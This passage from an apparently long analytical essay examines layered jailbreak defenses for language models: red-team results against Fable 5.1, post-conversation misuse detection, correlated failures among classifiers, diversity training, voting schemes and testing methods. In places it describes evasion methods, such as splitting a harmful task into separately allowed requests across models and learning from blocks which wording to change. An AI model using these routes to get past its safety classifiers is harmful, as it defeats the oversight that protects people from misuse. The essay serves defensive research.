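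The 99% figure applies to a technique the developers already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic also disputed another claimed jailbreak that month. Success rates depend partly on judgments about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

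Three outside companies tested the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1:

- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios. It also asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.
- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

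Trajectory Labs' partial successes are the most informative. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, and a less capable model supplied the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

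The old input and output classifiers had failed similarly, because neither read all the pieces together. Here the testers split the pieces across separate requests, and partly across separate models, so adding more classifiers that each read only one exchange wouldn't help.

### Checks after the conversation

Some of Anthropic's newer layers look for misuse spread across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't retain. The data stay in the customer's own cloud.

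Another layer asks Claude to assess each conversation right after responding. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that on Fable 5 this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false alarms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that the earlier layers can miss the same misuse, but it doesn't show how often they do.

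Self-assessment is apparently much weaker at blocking attacks immediately. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports that using it this way would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change. Anthropic instead reviews the flags later and groups them by organization, without alerting the user. One difference between this layer and the real-time classifiers is therefore that attackers can learn little from it.

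Records of real misuse are harder to interpret than tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks to fraud. Only one, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three months. The report also can include only misuse that Anthropic detected, so it would omit any attack that every layer missed.

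### Why success rates can't reveal failure correlation

A whole system's success rate is a single number, and very different ensembles can produce it. The first Constitutional Classifiers let through 4.4% of attacks, compared with 86% for the unguarded model. If we ignore any other effects, about 5.1% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked got past both classifiers. The formula for the joint miss rate allows many explanations, including these:

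| Input classifier misses | Output classifier misses | φ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6% | 22.6% | 0 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| 5.1% | 5.1% | 1 | 5.1% |

In the last case, an operator could remove either classifier without letting more of these attacks through. The success rate is the same in all three cases, so the operator can't use it to tell which one applies.

Counts of vulnerabilities per thousand queries are even less informative. They depend on how skilled and persistent the red-teamers are, and one vulnerability is a method that may work on many inputs. They also don't measure whether one classifier or several would have stopped a blocked query. A cascade doesn't measure this overlap either, because by design its second stage never evaluates what the first stage lets through.

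Zhang and colleagues' 78% figure comes closer, since it comes from comparing two detectors on the same conversations. Self-assessment misses 22% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flags. But that classifier also supplies the labels, so a harmful conversation that both detectors miss isn't counted as harmful.

To calculate φ, a developer would have to run every classifier on the same harmful inputs, including those that another classifier had already blocked. The labels would have to come from a source other than the classifiers. Each pair of classifiers requires only four counts: the inputs caught by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Separate counts for each type of attack would show which types both classifiers tend to miss. The developer would also need the unguarded model's results on the same inputs, as Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend. Even then,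 only a direct attack on the assembled system could measure its resistance to an adaptive attacker, as the gap between the predicted and measured results for Alotaibi and Ahmed's stacks showed.

Anthropic may already have most of these data for the probe and its text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues ran all three on the same roughly 7,000 exchanges and used a separate grader to judge whether the answers were harmful. If the probe's 1.4% applies to all of those exchanges, the probe missed about 100. Counting how many of these the Haiku classifier also missed would give a first estimate of φ.

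## What can reduce shared blind spots, and at what cost?

A developer who finds that several classifiers miss the same attacks can reduce these joint misses by training the classifiers differently, adding another kind of check, or retraining after each new attack. Most of these methods also block more harmless inputs or need more computing power, and some have worked only against attackers who don't adapt.

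### Training classifiers to fail differently

Most attempts to build diversity into training come from research on image classifiers. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members of an ensemble together and rewarded them for making different wrong guesses. For each picture, every member assigns a probability to each of L classes. Pang and colleagues leave out the true class and scale the other L − 1 probabilities into a vector of length 1. If the members' vectors are the columns of a matrix M, then:

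diversity = det(MᵀM)

This measure is 1 when the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 when any two are identical. All the members can still agree on the right answer, so accuracy on ordinary inputs need not fall. On CIFAR-10, a three-network ensemble trained with the reward misclassified 6.6% of ordinary pictures, versus 6.8% without it. With the reward, accuracy under one attack rose from 23% to 48%, and training took about 10% longer.

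That attack took just ten steps. A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defenses, including this one, by tailoring an attack to each (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

The formula also can't help a classifier that has only two possible answers. If the classes are "harmful" and "harmless", removing the true one leaves a single probability, which always scales to 1. All the members then have identical vectors, so the diversity is zero no matter how the developer trains them.

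A second method would be easier to adapt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, train each member on the weaknesses of the others. They alter a picture slightly until member j's inner layers respond as if it showed something else, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to isolate non-robust features. Every other member i then learns to give the altered picture x′_j its original label y:

minimize Σ_{j≠i} error_i(x′_j, y)

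In an ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% with Pang and colleagues' method. But accuracy was low when the attacker had full access to the ensemble. As the earlier geometric example showed, an attacker who targets all the members at once can succeed even if attacks on one rarely transfer to another.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried adding *adversarial training*, in which a classifier learns from attacks made against itself, to their method. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on ordinary pictures and on transferred attacks, but less accurate when an attacker with full access could make large changes. They attribute the lower accuracy to a network's limited capacity, because learning a varied set of fragile clues leaves less room for robust ones.

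*TRS* (2021) explains why some diversity training fails. A model's gradient at an input shows the direction in which a small change increases its error fastest. If S is the lowest cosine similarity between two models' gradients at any input, the chance that an attack on one also fools the other is at least:

C − k√(1 − S)

C and k depend on the models individually. Similar gradients therefore make transfer likely, but dissimilar gradients don't rule it out, because two decision boundaries can be very close even if the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. To limit transfer, the models must also be smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly from one input to the next. A training method that rewards both dissimilar gradients and smoothness beat six earlier ensembles against eight attacks with full access to the models.

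Smoothness also has a drawback. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis, studied the related approach of limiting how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. A tighter limit made each ensemble member harder to fool but also made the members more alike, so more attacks transferred between them. The thesis proposes another training method, LOTOS, to restore the diversity.

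Research on diverse ensembles continues, but *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still calls adversarial training the de facto standard. *Learning from Peers* (2025) applies adversarial training to a whole ensemble. *CEAR* (2026) combines diversity training with certification, a mathematical guarantee that changes to an input below a certain size will not alter the ensemble's answer. The guarantee holds even against adaptive attackers, but it rarely covers reworded jailbreaks because rewording usually changes too much of the text.

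A simpler precaution is to avoid training every member on the same model's outputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated how many different attacks it takes to break every chat model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after they trained all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus. For six models, mostly Qwen, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

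Part of this decline could come from each model becoming easier to attack. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the models fell by 15%, while their individual robustness fell by only 5%. Developers of safety classifiers often have a language model write the training examples, so using the same model to write them for every specialist might have a similar effect.

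### Training on every attack, or adding a generalist

Another option is to train one classifier on all the known attack types. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found in 2019 that training an image model against one kind of change can weaken its resistance to another. Pratyush Maini and colleagues responded with a router that identifies the kind of change and passes the image to a specialist. RouteGuard uses the same design for text, but it tied with a retrained generalist, which suggests that this trade-off is small when the system only has to decide whether to block.

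Training on more attack types doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained fake-image detectors on several attacks at once, and also tested them with one attack left out of training. More varied attacks generally helped, but the gains were uneven and did not fully make up for differences between the training and test data. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* warns that adversarial training can overfit to the kind of attack it uses.

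A developer can also keep the specialists and add a generalist under the any-flag rule. The two hypothetical specialists from earlier jointly miss 21.65% of all attacks and 90% of new ones. Suppose a generalist misses 30% of types A and B and 60% of new attacks, independently of the specialists within each type. The joint miss rate then falls to 11.9%, and an attacker who sends only new attacks succeeds 54% of the time instead of 90%.

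General-purpose safety classifiers can cover gaps that specialized ones share. Llama Guard did so on the three datasets where Cornacchia and colleagues' four specialized classifiers failed. But some attacks get past both kinds, such as the harmful words drawn as ASCII art that Waibl and colleagues tested.

The generalist also has to process all the traffic, which takes a lot of compute if it is a large model. If it were the second stage of a cascade, it couldn't catch attacks that the first stage let through, because it would never receive them. Using it to choose the specialists is risky too. Abbasi and colleagues rejected that design for images because an attack that fooled the generalist could also activate the wrong specialists.

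### Using disagreement as a signal

Disagreement between two checks on the same input may be a sign of an attack. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for a mismatch between a request and a reconstruction of it. A language model breaks the request into labeled parts, rewrites it from those parts alone, and compares the two versions. If a jailbreak scatters its harmful aim through code or a puzzle, some of that content tends to be lost in this process. A separate check tests whether the original request is harmful, and the system blocks the request if either check flags it.

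| Defense | Average attack success | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| Reconstruction check | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Direct check | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Both checks | 3.3% | 1.9% |

The false alarms overlapped, since independent ones would have totaled about 2.9%. The two checks seem to complement each other on attacks, even though both use the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. The reconstruction check stopped nearly all attacks disguised as code but did poorly on fluent jailbreaks written by another model, and the direct check did the reverse. Kohli found that rewording a judge's prompt barely reduced shared errors, but here the model does two quite different tasks.

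The 3.3% average is probably too low. On one set of role-play jailbreaks, the reconstruction check alone lowered attack success from 42.8% to 42.3%, the direct check alone lowered it to 32.6%, and the two together lowered it to 24.9%. If each check had given the same verdicts in the combined run as it did alone, the any-flag rule could not have brought the rate below 32.1%, so something must have varied between the runs. Replacing 24.9% with 32.1% would raise the average to 4.1%. Three adaptive attack methods did better, succeeding 4%, 10% and 22% of the time.

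Other systems count votes. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three small language models judge each answer from a chat model and flagged the answer if at least two called it harmful. They compared the median result across all 20 combinations of three judges from a pool of six with the result from three copies of one Llama model.

| Chat model | Harmful answers caught, three copies | Harmful answers caught, three different judges | False alarms, three copies | False alarms, three different judges |
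|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 49.6% | 43.6% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 49.5% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 68.2% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

In each row, the mixed group did better on one type of error and worse on the other. Some of the judges flag answers much more readily than the Llama model does, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of using stricter or looser judges.

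Answers flagged by more judges were still more likely to be harmful, with the sharpest rise between one flag and two. An operator could log answers with one flag, send those with two to a stronger reviewer, and block those with three. This would avoid blocking an answer because of a single false alarm, but it would require more reviewing.

The main weakness of vote counting is that a shared blind spot produces no disagreement. If all three judges miss an attack, it gets zero votes, just like a harmless answer. An adaptive attacker can aim for such a unanimous error, as He and colleagues did when they made every relevant member of specialists+1 output the same wrong digit. A reconstruction check is less vulnerable because it can flag a request that every ordinary judge classifies as harmless.

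### Retraining after each new attack

Developers can also accept that some new attacks will succeed and try to respond quickly. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed having a language model write many variations of a newly discovered jailbreak, then retraining an input classifier on them. In their tests, one example of each attack strategy was enough to sharply reduce how often that strategy succeeded. Training an extra classifier for each new attack can also work, as it did for Cornacchia and colleagues and for Anthropic after the Fable 5 bypass.

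Rapid retraining only works once someone has noticed the attack. Suppose attackers make 500 attempts a day with a new method that works half the time, and the developer takes three days to notice it and one day to retrain. About 1,000 attempts succeed in those four days. Halving the retraining time would prevent 125 of them, while noticing the attack a day and a half sooner would prevent 375. An attack that every classifier misses may go unnoticed for much longer, so rapid retraining depends on checks such as Anthropic's reviews of past conversations.

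### The cost in false alarms

Suppose ten specialists each flag 0.5% of harmless inputs, and the system blocks any input that at least one of them flags. If their false alarms are independent, the system blocks 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, of harmless inputs, compared with 0.5% if they all flag the same ones. On a million harmless prompts, that is about 44,000 more blocked. Ideally, the specialists would miss different harmful inputs but raise the same false alarms, but differences in training or mechanism that make their misses differ may make their false alarms differ too.

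The usual remedy is to raise the score each specialist needs to flag an input. If false alarms are independent, keeping the combined false-alarm rate at 0.5% means each of the ten specialists can flag only about 0.05% of harmless inputs. How much this reduces detection depends on how well the scores separate attacks from harmless text.

Suppose the ten specialists' scores on harmless inputs vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One kind of attack raises a single specialist's score by 3.86, enough for that specialist to catch 90% of such attacks at its original threshold. Another kind raises all ten scores by a smaller amount, 1.5.

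| Rule | False alarms | Catches attacks that one specialist recognizes | Catches attacks slightly suspicious to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag, original thresholds | 4.9% | 90% | 78% |
| Any flag, stricter thresholds | 0.5% | 72% | 31% |
| At least two flags, original thresholds | 0.1% | 4% | 42% |
| Sum of all ten scores | 0.5% | 9% | 98% |

At the same false alarm rate of 0.5%, the any-flag rule is far better for the first kind of attack and the sum is far better for the second. The sum works so well there because random variation in the ten scores partly cancels out, so it would do less well if the scores were correlated. An ensemble of specialists needs the any-flag rule for attacks that only one member recognizes, but that rule makes poor use of weak evidence spread across several members. A developer could use both rules, with a strict threshold for each specialist and another for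 the sum, but this would slightly increase false alarms or require slightly stricter thresholds.

These calculations treat the classifiers as separate filters. Combining safeguards that change how the model answers can cause further refusals, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack.

### How to test an ensemble

A useful test must include attacks that the classifiers were not trained for. For each attack type, the developer should retrain the whole ensemble without any examples of that type and measure how many of those attacks get through. Holding out one dataset is not enough if others contain similar attacks, as Fomin's results on openly harmful requests showed. The harmless test prompts should also come from new sources, because a classifier may have learned to recognize the style of the old ones.

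The developer should also run the same attacks on the model with no safeguards, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, so that the classifiers aren't credited with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. Every classifier should run on every input, even after another has flagged it. The developer can then count, for each classifier, the otherwise successful attacks that only it flags and the harmless inputs that only it blocks. Under the any-flag rule, these are exactly the inputs whose outcome would change if the developer removed that classifier. For Yang's pack of extra rules, for example, the first count would have been zero.

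Counting the attacks that only one member catches requires a fairly large sample. If a member catches nothing that the others miss in 300 randomly chosen attacks, the share of such attacks that it alone catches could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The developer should also count each attack type separately, since a member that adds little on average may be the only one that detects a rare type.

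Finally, someone has to attack the assembled system and have enough time to adapt their attacks to it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even evaluations that tried adaptive attacks were often incomplete. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses they studied, and they concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing. The search for attacks should start from prompts that already work on the unguarded model or get past individual classifiers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's first experiment, which didn't start from such prompts, a stack of six safeguards looked impenetrable.

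Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method could be a useful addition. It searches for one input that fools as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. They designed it for separate models, where an attacker can use a different input against each. An attacker can get past an any-flag ensemble only with a single input that fools every member, so the ensemble has failed if the first search finds one. If the method finds that two or more inputs are needed, the ensemble may still be vulnerable, because the method can overestimate how many an attacker needs.
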